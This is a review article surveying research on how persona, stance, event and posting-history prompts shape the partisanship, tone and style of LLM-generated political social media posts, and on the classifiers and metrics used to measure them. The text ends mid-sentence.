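# How persona, stance and role prompts shape the political content of AI-generated social media posts

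## What the prompt supplies and how the posts are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next likely word or part of a word. Social scientists use these models to write political social media posts that simulate users of X or Facebook in experiments. The models could also write posts for a network of fake accounts, as Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*. The request given to the model, called the prompt, often contains more than a topic. It may describe the supposed writer, tell the model to take a side, or report an event for the post to respond to. These additions can change the post's tone, vocabulary and partisanship, meaning how clearly it favours one party or side. Researchers disagree about whether they also make the post more like what real people write.

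### How a cue changes the words

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, forum threads and other documents continue. Predicting the next line of a forum argument requires some model of the person writing it, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, so pre-training leaves the model able to imitate many kinds of writer. Developers then adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The result is an instruction-tuned model. It still works by continuation: the user's request is the start of a document and the reply is a likely rest of it. In symbols, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive words of the post:

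P(post | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

The probability of each word in the post depends on the prompt and on the words already generated, so an angry opening makes an angry second sentence more likely. If the prompt contains the word "landlord", the model does not look up what landlords think. The word makes whatever tended to accompany it in training more likely, which presumably includes posts by landlords and many jokes and complaints about them.

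When the prompt names no speaker and no side, the model is likely to reply as the trained assistant would. The style and political slant of that reply are the model's default tone. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but the basic point about political posts follows almost entirely from the formula.

### Six kinds of cue

A persona describes the person the model is to write as, with details such as age, job, party and beliefs. A role is narrower and assigns a position or occupation, such as senator, journalist or teacher. A stance instruction requires the model to support or oppose something, whoever the speaker is. An event description sets out what has happened and what the post should respond to. A leaning label gives only the speaker's political side, as a word or a number. A posting history is a set of a user's real earlier posts for the model to imitate.

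In an invented example, the city council of Marlow Bay votes to cap rent rises, and somebody asks a model for a post about the vote. Each row adds one cue to everything above it.

| Added to the prompt | What it fixes | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request: "Write a social media post about rent caps." | The topic | Speaker, side, occasion, length |
| Event description: "Last night the Marlow Bay council voted 5 to 4 to cap rent rises at 3 per cent a year." | The facts and the narrow margin | Whether this is good news |
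| Role: "You are a member of the council." | A position, and probably an official's manner | Which way the member voted |
| Persona: "You are 61, you let out two flats, and repair bills worry you." | Some interests and a life | Party, and how much biography to mention |
| Leaning label: "Your politics are +0.6, where −1 is left and +1 is right." | A general side | The view of this particular cap |
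| Stance instruction: "Oppose the cap." | The verdict | The grounds, and whether to argue with supporters or insult them |
| Posting history: ten earlier posts by the same member | Examples of length, spelling, emoji use and favourite targets | Which habits to carry over, and how often |

The model fills every gap in the right-hand column with something. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave GPT-4o personas made of gender, age, education, class and political orientation, and invited it to assume whatever else it liked. For a young, middle-class conservative woman it supplied line dancing, a Bible and peach cobbler. Her liberal male counterpart got avocado toast and a podcast. None of this was in the persona. (The prompt also asked for posts that were positive in nature, so their good cheer is poor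 evidence of GPT-4o's default tone.)

A prompt that gives only a political leaning leaves even more unspecified. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families write replies on behalf of 1,186 real users of X. In one condition, the prompt gave the user's leaning as a number from −1 (support for Harris or Biden) to +1 (support for Trump). Given a score of −0.64, a small DeepSeek model once responded with remarks on how to build a political simulation. The other condition replaced the number with usernames, a biography and 30 of the user's own tweets.

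Examples also show a model what form its posts should take, which descriptions may fail to do. Schwager and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to predict real users' English replies on X. With no information about the user, its replies were 4.4 times as long as the real ones. With a written biography, they were 4.9 times as long, even though the biographies described the user's writing style. With a posting history of up to 29 earlier exchanges, they were only 1.1 times as long. A larger model might follow a biography's description of style more closely. Still, if a measure depends on length, a difference between two prompts may have nothing to do with politics.

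In the last row of the Marlow Bay table, the anger in a post against the cap could come from the flats, the +0.6, the instruction to oppose or the old posts. Only ablation, removing one part of the prompt while keeping the rest fixed, can separate their effects.

### Scoring the posts

Most studies generate too many posts for people to read, so they rely on classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. To measure political stance, Nudo and colleagues used the classifier that Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Political DEBATE*. It takes a post and a short hypothesis, such as that the author supports a certain candidate, and determines whether the post supports the hypothesis. A post that explicitly supports the Republican side scores +1, one that supports the Democratic side scores −1, and any other post scores 0. A user's leaning is the mean score of 50 of their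 posts, and Nudo and colleagues count users with a mean above 0.25 as Republican.

Suppose a user has 20 posts at +1, five at −1 and 25 at 0. The mean is 15/50, or 0.30, so the user counts as a Republican although half the posts take no side. A model imitating this user could score +1 on every post and match the category perfectly, yet still be a poor imitation. Nearly half of the real replies in the study (1,877 of 3,893) scored 0. The scale also measures only whether support is explicit, so a mild endorsement and a tirade both get +1. Because the scale is tied to parties, a furious post against the Marlow Bay rent cap that named no party or candidate would probably score 0, unless the researcher wrote a new hypothesis about rents.

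The toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how rude or disrespectful a text is. It usually comes from Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Nudo and colleagues counted posts scoring above 0.6 as toxic, which included about 5 per cent of the real replies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any ordinary set of posts. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of readers would object. They also note that researchers have often chosen their cut-offs ad hoc.

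Measuring hashtags and emojis requires only counting. The usual comparison divides the share of generated posts that contain a given symbol by the share of human posts that contain it, so 1 means equal use and 10 means tenfold overuse. The count is reliable, but the ratio can be unreliable because people rarely use these symbols. Among the 782 real replies that Nudo and colleagues' classifier scored as pro-Democratic, 96 per cent had no hashtag, and the whole set contained only 27 hashtags. A ratio for any single hashtag is therefore based on very few human uses.

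Lexical diversity is how varied the vocabulary of a set of posts is. A common formula is

lexical diversity = log(distinct words) / log(all words)

which equals 1 if no word ever repeats. A set of 200 words, 120 of them distinct, gives 4.79/5.30, or 0.90. A set of 20,000 words with 3,000 distinct gives 8.01/9.90, or 0.81. Both could come from the same person. As a text grows, its writer keeps reusing old words and runs short of new ones, so the figure falls with size alone. Anyone who sets 200 words from one source against 20,000 from another will find the first more varied, whoever wrote it.

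Nudo and colleagues dealt with this by adding tweets one at a time, in 100 random orders, and plotting the average curve. They removed function words and hashtags, and added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero for one-word posts. The models' vocabulary generally looked richer than people's on small samples and poorer on large ones, so a study that used a single sample size could report either result. The curves do not fully equalise the sets, because they match the number of tweets and the tweets differ in length. The real pro-Democratic replies averaged about 8.5 counted words, and those of the smaller Mistral model, working from posting histories, about 12.6. Matching the number of words would give a cleaner comparison. No version of the formula detects meaning. For example, "I'll vote for her" and "I'll never vote for her" use nearly the same words.

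### What the classifiers get wrong

Burnham and colleagues trained and tested the stance classifier almost entirely on text that people wrote. Of the 201,691 documents they assembled, a language model had generated only 1,363. They also discarded documents on which the human label and GPT-4's label disagreed, which probably removed many of the ambiguous ones. High accuracy on the remaining documents is therefore weak evidence that the classifier handles sarcasm or generated posts well. Posts that contain two voices are also known to be hard to classify. On quote tweets, where one person comments on another's words, the labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, had a correlation of only 0.29 with the correct labels. The larger Political DEBATE model reached 0.88 after training on such posts.

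Perspective has a worse record on political language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison with human coders' judgements of incivility in congressional tweets, in which its F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was at most 0.33 at any cut-off. Its scores do not account for who is speaking or to whom. Jigsaw has also retrained it without announcing every change, and rescoring one well-known benchmark with a later version nearly halved the number of texts that counted as toxic. Comparing human and generated posts scored by the same version is safer than relying on either group's scores alone, but only if the errors affect both groups equally. They may not if models insult people more plainly than people do. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stops after December 31, 2026, and nobody will then be able to use it to rescore the posts in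 older studies.

The problem remains when a general language model does the labelling. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested such labelling and found that the risk of a wrong statistical conclusion was about one in three for the strongest models tested and one in two for the smallest. The risk was no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed with one another.

### Two baselines

Suppose that 45 per cent of the posts a model writes as a Marlow Bay landlord insult the council. Interpreting that figure requires two comparisons. The first is with posts the same model writes when the prompt gives no speaker or side, which shows whether the persona had any effect. If 5 per cent of those posts insult the council, the persona has added 40 percentage points. The second is with real landlords' posts. If 30 per cent of those do so, the persona has overshot by 15 points. Without this second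 comparison, the rise from 5 to 45 per cent could be mistaken for successful imitation.

The wording of the unconditioned prompt can also affect the measured stance. He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, used requests such as "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet" for the default and asked for a liberal or conservative viewpoint in the other condition. They wrote ten versions of each so that the result would not depend on a single phrasing. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found that the same model gave systematically different stance estimates on the same topic depending on whether the prompts came from fill-in templates or read like something a user would type. The gap was most visible when the prompts were meant to be neutral.

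Asking readers whether a post seems real is a poor substitute for comparing it with real posts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models personas drawn from real users. A trained classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The toxicity score was among the features that best separated the two. The best human baseline comes from the same platform and the same occasion, as when Nudo and colleagues had each model answer the same tweet as the real user.

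### Where researchers disagree

*Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) supports the view that a model with enough information about a person and an event can reproduce much of how such people respond. In a test of 36 models, He and colleagues found that naming a side shifts the tone somewhat but leaves much of the model's own tone in place. Nudo and colleagues argue that political cues, especially posting histories, turn users into caricatures, a tendency they call generative exaggeration.

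Depending on which of these views is right, adding a cue should greatly narrow the gap between generated and human posts, leave it much the same, or push the generated posts past the human ones. The evidence on hostility is mixed. Marigliano and colleagues' simulated people showed too little anger, while several of Nudo and colleagues' models were more toxic than the users they imitated. This difference could come from the models, the cues or the ways of measuring. It is also unclear whether more information about a speaker brings the posts closer to that person's or only moves them further from the model's default, and whether slight errors in each simulated speaker cancel out across a thousand speakers or all lean the same way.

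## The case that a prompt can reproduce a political voice

The optimistic view of conditioning is that a model can imitate many kinds of writers after pre-training, so it may still be able to write as a conservative even if its default tone leans left.

### Many voices in one model

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave an early and influential statement of this view in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that had been pre-trained but not further trained on dialogues. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases, for and against the same groups, rather than the single bias critics usually assumed, and that the right prompt could select among them. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in particular human groups.

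Their prompts were backstories, personas written in the first person from the answers of real survey respondents. One backstory per respondent gave them what they called a silicon sample. The method separates two quantities:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model supplies the first term on the right and a representative survey supplies the second. Suppose that 10 per cent of Marlow Bay's tenants and 70 per cent of its landlords oppose the rent cap, and that tenants wrote 80 per cent of the model's training text about rents. Without correction, the model would put opposition at 22 per cent. If the town is half tenants and half landlords, the correct figure is 40 per cent. The researcher can get that figure by sampling backstories in those proportions, but only if the model reproduces each group's views accurately.

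Argyle and colleagues used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. They had GPT-3 produce its own lists from backstories matching the respondents, and 2,873 people then judged 7,675 lists without knowing which were human. These judges took 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be human. They rated 38.6 per cent of the human lists and 39.9 per cent of GPT-3's as extreme, so GPT-3 showed little sign of exaggeration. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 per cent of the human lists and 52.2 per cent of GPT-3's, both well above the 33 per cent expected from chance.

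The second test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The backstories included race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about whom the person had voted for. Mitt Romney received 39.1 per cent of the simulated votes in 2012, against 40.4 per cent of the votes respondents reported. Donald Trump received 43.2 per cent of the simulated votes against 47.7 per cent of the reported votes in 2016, and 47.2 against 41.2 per cent in 2020. Across individuals, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was at least 0.90 in all three years, but the match was poor for pure independents.

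That exception matters because the backstory stated the respondent's party. A rule that everyone votes for their own party would also have done well, and it would have failed on the same people. A third test, which is harder to dismiss, gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers differed from that in the human data by an average of only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

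Argyle and colleagues claimed that a model could simulate groups, not specific individuals, and their evidence consists of four-word lists and survey answers. This is a good reason to think that a persona can produce the right opinions. It is much weaker evidence about a 40-word post, where the model also has to choose a tone, a target and a length. Chat models have also replaced GPT-3, the model they used, and some later survey simulations have overstated partisanship.

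### Answers that pass for a politician's

Longer texts by named people are a more demanding test. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took 520 answers by 112 panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which the audience questions politicians, journalists and other guests. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions, prompting it to mimic each panellist in about 200 words and a conversational tone. The persona was only the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, with no posting history or sample of the person's speech.

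The raters were a representative sample of 948 British adults. They rated the answers in June 2024, according to the journal version, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*. At first they knew only that the material came from *Question Time*. One group saw a single answer with the speaker's name. A second saw the real and generated answers side by side, and a third also saw the speaker's biography.

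The generated answers received higher average ratings in every comparison. Herbold and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For single answers, d was 0.66 for authenticity, 1.25 for coherence and 1.23 for relevance. The authenticity gap fell to 0.22 when answers were shown side by side, and it was 0.28 with biographies.

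Herbold and colleagues tested whether raters would believe any answer with a politician's name on it by attaching real answers to the wrong panellist. Raters judged these answers less authentic (d = 0.46), so they were using some knowledge of who would say what. But the study did not include answers generated for an unnamed member of the same party. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether GPT-4 Turbo captured the person or only a plausible party line, for which a Wikipedia paragraph would be enough.

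The large gaps in coherence and relevance are less impressive than they look, because the panellists were talking live on television while the model was composing text. A few of the participants pointed this out.

Raters judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from what the person had really said, and only about a third to be similar, which is more damaging to the idea of a reproduced voice. Similarity was not notably related to how authentic an answer seemed. In style, the real speakers used far more phrases such as "I think" (d = 1.05), while the generated answers had more varied vocabulary (d = 1.67) and repeated more of the question's words (d = 1.81). An existing classifier could sort real answers from generated ones with 89 per cent accuracy. These differences do not appear to have bothered the raters. GPT-4's imitations of Reddit users also passed manual inspection,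 although Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) could separate them from real comments by computer in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*.

Herbold and colleagues regard this result mainly as a danger, because a forger only needs people to believe the answer. It is also a reason for caution in simulation, because readers compare a text with their idea of the politician, and a generated text can match that idea while attributing to the politician something he or she never said.

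### Moving a model's measured ideology

Questionnaires measure a model's political position without relying on readers' impressions. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), seven open-weight models answered the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 synthetic personas. The test has 62 statements with four levels of agreement, and it places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

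The personas were descriptions of one or a few sentences, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. With every model, most of them landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, but some spread beyond it. On a grid laid over the compass, the personas reached between 14 and 35 per cent of the cells with the four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and between 37 and 49 per cent with the three models above 70 billion. A single persona was enough to fill a cell, so these figures measure the range of positions a model reached, not how the personas were distributed across them. Occupations had predictable effects, with business personas tending to move right on economics and history personas left.

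Bernardelle and colleagues then added a leaning label to each persona, either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian". The table gives the effect of each label as Cohen's d, where positive values are shifts towards the right or authority and negative values are shifts towards the left or liberty.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
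|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.50 | −1.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.99 | 2.92 | −0.54 | −1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.77 | 3.94 | −0.90 |
| Zephyr-7B | 1.68 | 2.12 | 1.08 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.88 | 4.32 | −0.98 | −1.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.35 | 4.15 | −0.88 | −1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.67 | 5.71 | −1.81 | −2.75 |

These effects are enormous by the standards of social science, partly because the personas' starting scores were so close together. Cohen's d divides the shift by the spread of scores, so Qwen2.5-7B's shift of 2.83 points gives a d of 3.94, while Llama-3.1-8B's larger shift of 4.52 points gives only 2.99. The shifts in points were also large. The right-authoritarian label moved Llama-3.1-70B by 4.67 points on the economic axis and 7.18 on the social axis, while the left-libertarian label moved it by 1.02 and 1.90. An obvious explanation is that the personas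 were already in the left-libertarian quadrant and had less room to move. A small check on GPT-5.1, with 100 personas, showed the same asymmetry.

Three of the small models moved to the economic right under the left-libertarian label, which a lack of room to move left cannot explain. That result is also not stable across studies. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024), the group's first study, tested the same two labels on the same four small model families. Under the left-libertarian label, all four economic shifts had the opposite sign from those in the later study. Mistral moved 2.18 points left in the first study and 0.68 points right in the second. The second study cleaned up the persona descriptions beforehand, which may or may not be the reason. The right-authoritarian result held in both studies.

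Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shows how much a model's answers shift from wording alone. Such paraphrases moved Mistral-7B's average position by 1.57 points, slightly more than the 1.42 points (both axes combined) produced by the left-libertarian label. For Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrasing produced a shift of 0.73 points and the right-authoritarian label a shift of 8.57. A blunt label therefore moves the larger models' questionnaire answers far more than rewording does, though a leftward label may not steer the small models at all.

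Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, reached the compatible conclusion that, for models that run on ordinary hardware, the design of a political persona mattered more than the choice of model.

The compass studies lack a human standard for comparison. Nobody knows where a real Sri Lankan athletics coach would score, and Bernardelle and colleagues say they were testing how far the models would move, not whether they moved to the right place. Ticking "strongly agree" is also much easier than writing what a person who strongly agrees would post.

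### What a partisan user would endorse

Reacting to a post is closer to what people do on social media than answering a questionnaire is. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models, all under 10 billion parameters, how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). They told each model to answer as "a typical social media user", a left-leaning one or a right-leaning one. The partisan prompts specified only the user's political leaning.

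The material was 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The average scores, from a statistical model that allows for differences between the six language models, were these:

| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
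|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without persuasion techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without persuasion techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The two sides barely differed on plain tweets but were a full point apart on persuasive ones, where the simulated right-leaning user accounted for most of the distance from the typical user. In the news passages the gap grew from 0.24 to about 0.5. A single adjective can therefore change a model's reaction to some texts more than others, as someone building a simulated audience would hope.

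The topics that Antelmi and colleagues found in the tweets include "Ukrainian Nazis", "Azov Nazis" and "Donbass Genocide", so many of the persuasive tweets probably argued Russia's case. The models' ratings as conservatives may therefore reflect a guess about the American right's view of Ukraine rather than its taste for loaded language. No left- or right-leaning people rated the same tweets, so that guess is unchecked. The neutral condition is not quite a default either, because it names a speaker, a "typical" user, who may bring other stereotypes. Scores on the tweets also changed by an average of 1.05 points when Antelmi and colleagues reworded the question and reversed the scale, although the main patterns broadly survived.

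### Checks against what real people did

A simulated persona can sound authentic to readers, shift a questionnaire score or match what real people post, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a simulated landlord in Marlow Bay could convince the neighbours and score +6 on the questionnaire's economic scale, yet write about property rights when the town's actual landlords post about boilers. Only a comparison with the actual landlords' posts would reveal the mismatch.

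The optimists' best evidence of that kind comes from simulated votes. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models vote as each of 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. Each persona gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. Llama-3.1-70B, whose training data ended before the first of these votes, reached a weighted F1 of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for predicting a vote in favour every time. With no persona, the model supported 43 of the 47 proposals, so most of its opposition came from the personas.

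The prompt also contained speeches from the debate with names and parties removed, so the model might have done well by recognising its own side's speech. Kreutner and colleagues tested this by replacing the speeches with generated ones that argued the opposite. When the model answered without reasoning first, F1 fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Most of the useful information evidently came from the identity in the prompt, and the national party was the most useful part of it. The model did best on centre-left and liberal groups and worst on groups at either end of the political spectrum, which is a problem for anyone simulating angrier social media posts. It almost never predicted an abstention.

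*Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) compares Donald Trump's tweets with imitations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one standard measure of reading ease, GPT-4o and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable from Trump. But all three models' imitations were too predictable, even though Trump's tweets are very well known. Median perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word, was 65 for Trump, 38 for GPT-4o, 52 for Gemini and 32 for Claude.

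Training on real posts can bring the output nearer. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, adjusted Llama-2-7B on tweets by American liberals and conservatives, 4.7 million from each side, each paired with an instruction to generate a liberal or conservative perspective. They then asked for 1,000 posts per side on issues such as lockdowns, abortion and guns, and compared them with real tweets on the same issues. For each issue they counted the share of posts with each stance, emotion or moral theme and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

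D = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is a category's share among the generated posts and q its share among the real ones. Identical distributions give 0.

The trained model matched real partisans' moral themes more closely than the original Llama-2 did in every comparison, and their emotions in nearly every one. For stance, training helped in nine of ten comparisons on Covid-19 but in only two of ten on abortion. One possible reason is that the training tweets stopped in April 2020, while the abortion tweets dated from 2022 and early 2023, a period that included the Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*.

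Prompting alone can't take credit for this success, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. The original Llama-2 received the same instructions, so its results show the effect of labeling a political leaning in the prompt without fine-tuning. On bodily autonomy in the abortion debate, its divergence from the emotions in real tweets was 1.90 for liberals and 1.91 for conservatives. After fine-tuning, the divergence was 0.29 and 0.31.

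## The case that the model's default tone persists

Some researchers think the original Llama-2's poor match with real partisans' emotions is typical of prompting. In their view, a political cue changes which side a post takes much more than it changes the post's emotion, hostility or style.

Suppose someone asks a model to write a post as a landlord who opposes the Marlow Bay rent cap. It might produce "As a landlord, I worry that this cap could hurt the very tenants it aims to protect." A real landlord might post "5-4!! fix your own boilers then". The instruction makes praise for the cap unlikely, but a polite objection satisfies it as well as a rude one, and developers train chat models to be polite.

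A ratio makes the claim more exact:

share of the gap closed = (with cue − default) / (real people − default)

If 10 per cent of a model's default posts oppose the cap, compared with 75 per cent of the posts it writes as a landlord and 80 per cent of real landlords' posts, the persona has closed 65/70, or 93 per cent, of the gap in stance. If the share of angry posts rises only from 5 to 12 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among real landlords, the persona has closed 7/35, or 20 per cent, of the gap in anger. The default-tone view predicts that a persona will close more of the gap in stance than in tone. A figure above 100 per cent would mean that the persona had overshot the real posts.

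### Emotions in tweets on Covid-19 and abortion

A 2024 study by He and colleagues measured the emotional tone of posts from 36 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The researchers collected tweets about Covid-19 and abortion, and estimated each user's political leaning from the news outlets they shared. Each model wrote 2,000 posts per topic with the default prompts and 2,000 more for each political viewpoint. The same classifier scored the tweets and the generated posts for 11 emotions, including anger, fear and optimism.

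Their measure of alignment is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of emotions:

alignment = 1 − √(½ Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m))

Here p is an emotion's share among people's posts, q is its share among the model's and m is the average of the two. Alignment is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no emotions in common. Suppose that people's posts are 60 per cent angry and 40 per cent joyful, while the model's are 30 per cent angry and 70 per cent joyful. The averages are then 45 per cent for anger and 55 per cent for joy. The two sums come to 0.065 and 0.068, half their total is 0.067, and the square root of that is 0.26. Subtracting this from 1 gives an alignment of 0.74.

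Before calculating the published scores, He and colleagues weighted the emotions by their closeness on a wheel devised by the psychologist Robert Plutchik, so that mistaking joy for love counts as a smaller error than mistaking joy for anger. Anger and joy are a quarter-turn apart on the wheel and count as half alike. In the example, this weighting would turn 60/40 and 30/70 into roughly 53/47 and 43/57, and raise the alignment to about 0.91. A score therefore means little until it is compared with the alignment between liberals' and conservatives' own tweets. Nearly every model scored below that level, meaning that its emotional tone was further from either side's than the two sides' tones were from each other.

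On Covid-19, every model's default tone was closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Naming a side in the prompt brought 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models closer to that side's tone, but nearly all the models remained below the partisan baseline. Even when the prompt asked for a conservative viewpoint, all 12 stayed closer to liberals, by about the same margin as in their default tone. On abortion, naming a side had less effect, and the models had no clear lean.

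For most of the models that improved, naming either side brought the tone closer to both sides, so a request for a conservative viewpoint could make a model's writing emotionally more like that of liberals. He et al. suggest that any ideological keyword shifts a model toward political discourse. Their results on mask mandates point to a simpler explanation. By default, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote with much more optimism and much less anger and disgust than people on either side. Asking for a liberal viewpoint left this cheerfulness in place, but asking for a conservative one replaced some of it with negative emotions, which brought the tone closer to both sides.

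A label can change the tone, at least in one direction, so the strongest version of the default-tone view is wrong. The liberal lean on Covid-19 may also partly reflect the model's upbeat tone. If liberals' tweets were slightly more hopeful than conservatives', an upbeat model would match liberals better whatever its politics. He and colleagues instead suspect that liberal social media posts dominated the training data. Their test can't separate these explanations because it compared emotions and moral themes, not policy positions.

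### Consensus and dissent on Reddit

Cirulli and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would disagree with other users in a political forum. They took 2016 threads from two Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton, and removed a real comment from each thread. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to write the missing comment as the user who had posted it. Every prompt included the thread. Some gave no posting history, while others added the user's real comments from 2015, an invented comment supporting the forum's candidate, or an invented comment attacking that candidate.

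When the prompt contained no history, most of the generated comments were neutral, and only 1.8 per cent in the Trump forum and 0.6 per cent in the Clinton forum opposed the candidate. Real histories produced more support and almost no opposition, although 22.3 per cent of the histories in the Trump forum and 11.0 per cent in the Clinton forum opposed the candidate. More than half of the output supported the candidate when the prompt contained an invented supportive comment, but less than 30 per cent opposed the candidate when it contained an invented attack. Violent language appeared in at most about 1 per cent of comments, whatever the history.

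The invented attack was a weak cue, however. It was a single comment of about 50 words, set against a whole thread written mostly by the candidate's supporters, and the prompt never told GPT-4 Turbo to disagree. The invented comments also didn't fit the dates of the threads. One called for Trump "back" and another complained about his time in office, but the threads were from before he had held office. The study also didn't compare the output with comments from real dissenters. The real comments in these threads were mostly neutral, so 30 per cent could be about right for an opponent in an unfriendly forum.

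The difference between the supportive and hostile conditions is better evidence, since both used one invented comment. But in these forums a supporter agrees with the thread and an attacker has to contradict it, so GPT-4 Turbo may have been agreeing with the previous speakers rather than defaulting to a mild tone. Putting the anti-Trump user in the Clinton forum would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

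Field evidence suggests that language models can make political comments more ideologically extreme but less toxic. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' more conservative, enough to move a median author into the most extreme 30 per cent of their side. Over the same period, toxicity fell enough to move a median comment to about the 20th percentile of toxicity. Comments that a model had probably helped to write tended to move towards the position of the post they answered.

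The default-tone view predicts this combination of more partisanship and less hostility. But the study is observational, and Wang and colleagues had to infer who had used a model from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its words were. Toxicity also fell among comments that looked human, so polite machine prose can't be the only reason for the drop.

### Style and meaning

Style is even less responsive than emotion to a description of the speaker. Pagan and colleagues (2025) tested this with replies by 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky. Eight of their nine open-weight models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and one had 70 billion. They used five set-ups, each of which added something to the one before:

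| Set-up | What it added | Effect on a classifier's accuracy at spotting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A request for a short reply | Starting point |
| Persona | A description by GPT-4o of the user's interests and style | Almost none, or slightly higher |
| Examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
| Retrieved context | The user's earlier posts on similar subjects | About 2 to 10 points lower |
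| Fine-tuning | Further training on users' replies | Mixed |

Fine-tuning made some instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made several base models, which have only had pre-training, easier to detect. Even with the best set-up for each model, the classifier identified replies from most of the base models with 75 to 85 per cent accuracy.

Detectability is only an indirect measure of tone, because a persona could make a mild reply angry without removing the hashtags that identify it as AI-generated. Pagan and colleagues therefore also examined which features distinguished AI-generated text from human text. With the best set-ups, hashtags and emojis became less useful for detecting AI text, but the toxicity score remained useful and moved up the ranking on X and Reddit. It could have moved up simply because other differences had shrunk. On X, the number of subjects and emotions on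 which the vocabulary often differed fell from between 15 and 20 to seven, which still included positive emotion.

As these gains were made, the generated replies became somewhat less similar in meaning to the real ones. Pagan and colleagues measured this by turning each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the generated reply's list with the real one's. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 with a persona alone to 0.20 with the best set-ups.

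They then had each model write 20 candidate replies. One method selected the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply, and the other selected the candidate that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing. The median similarities were:

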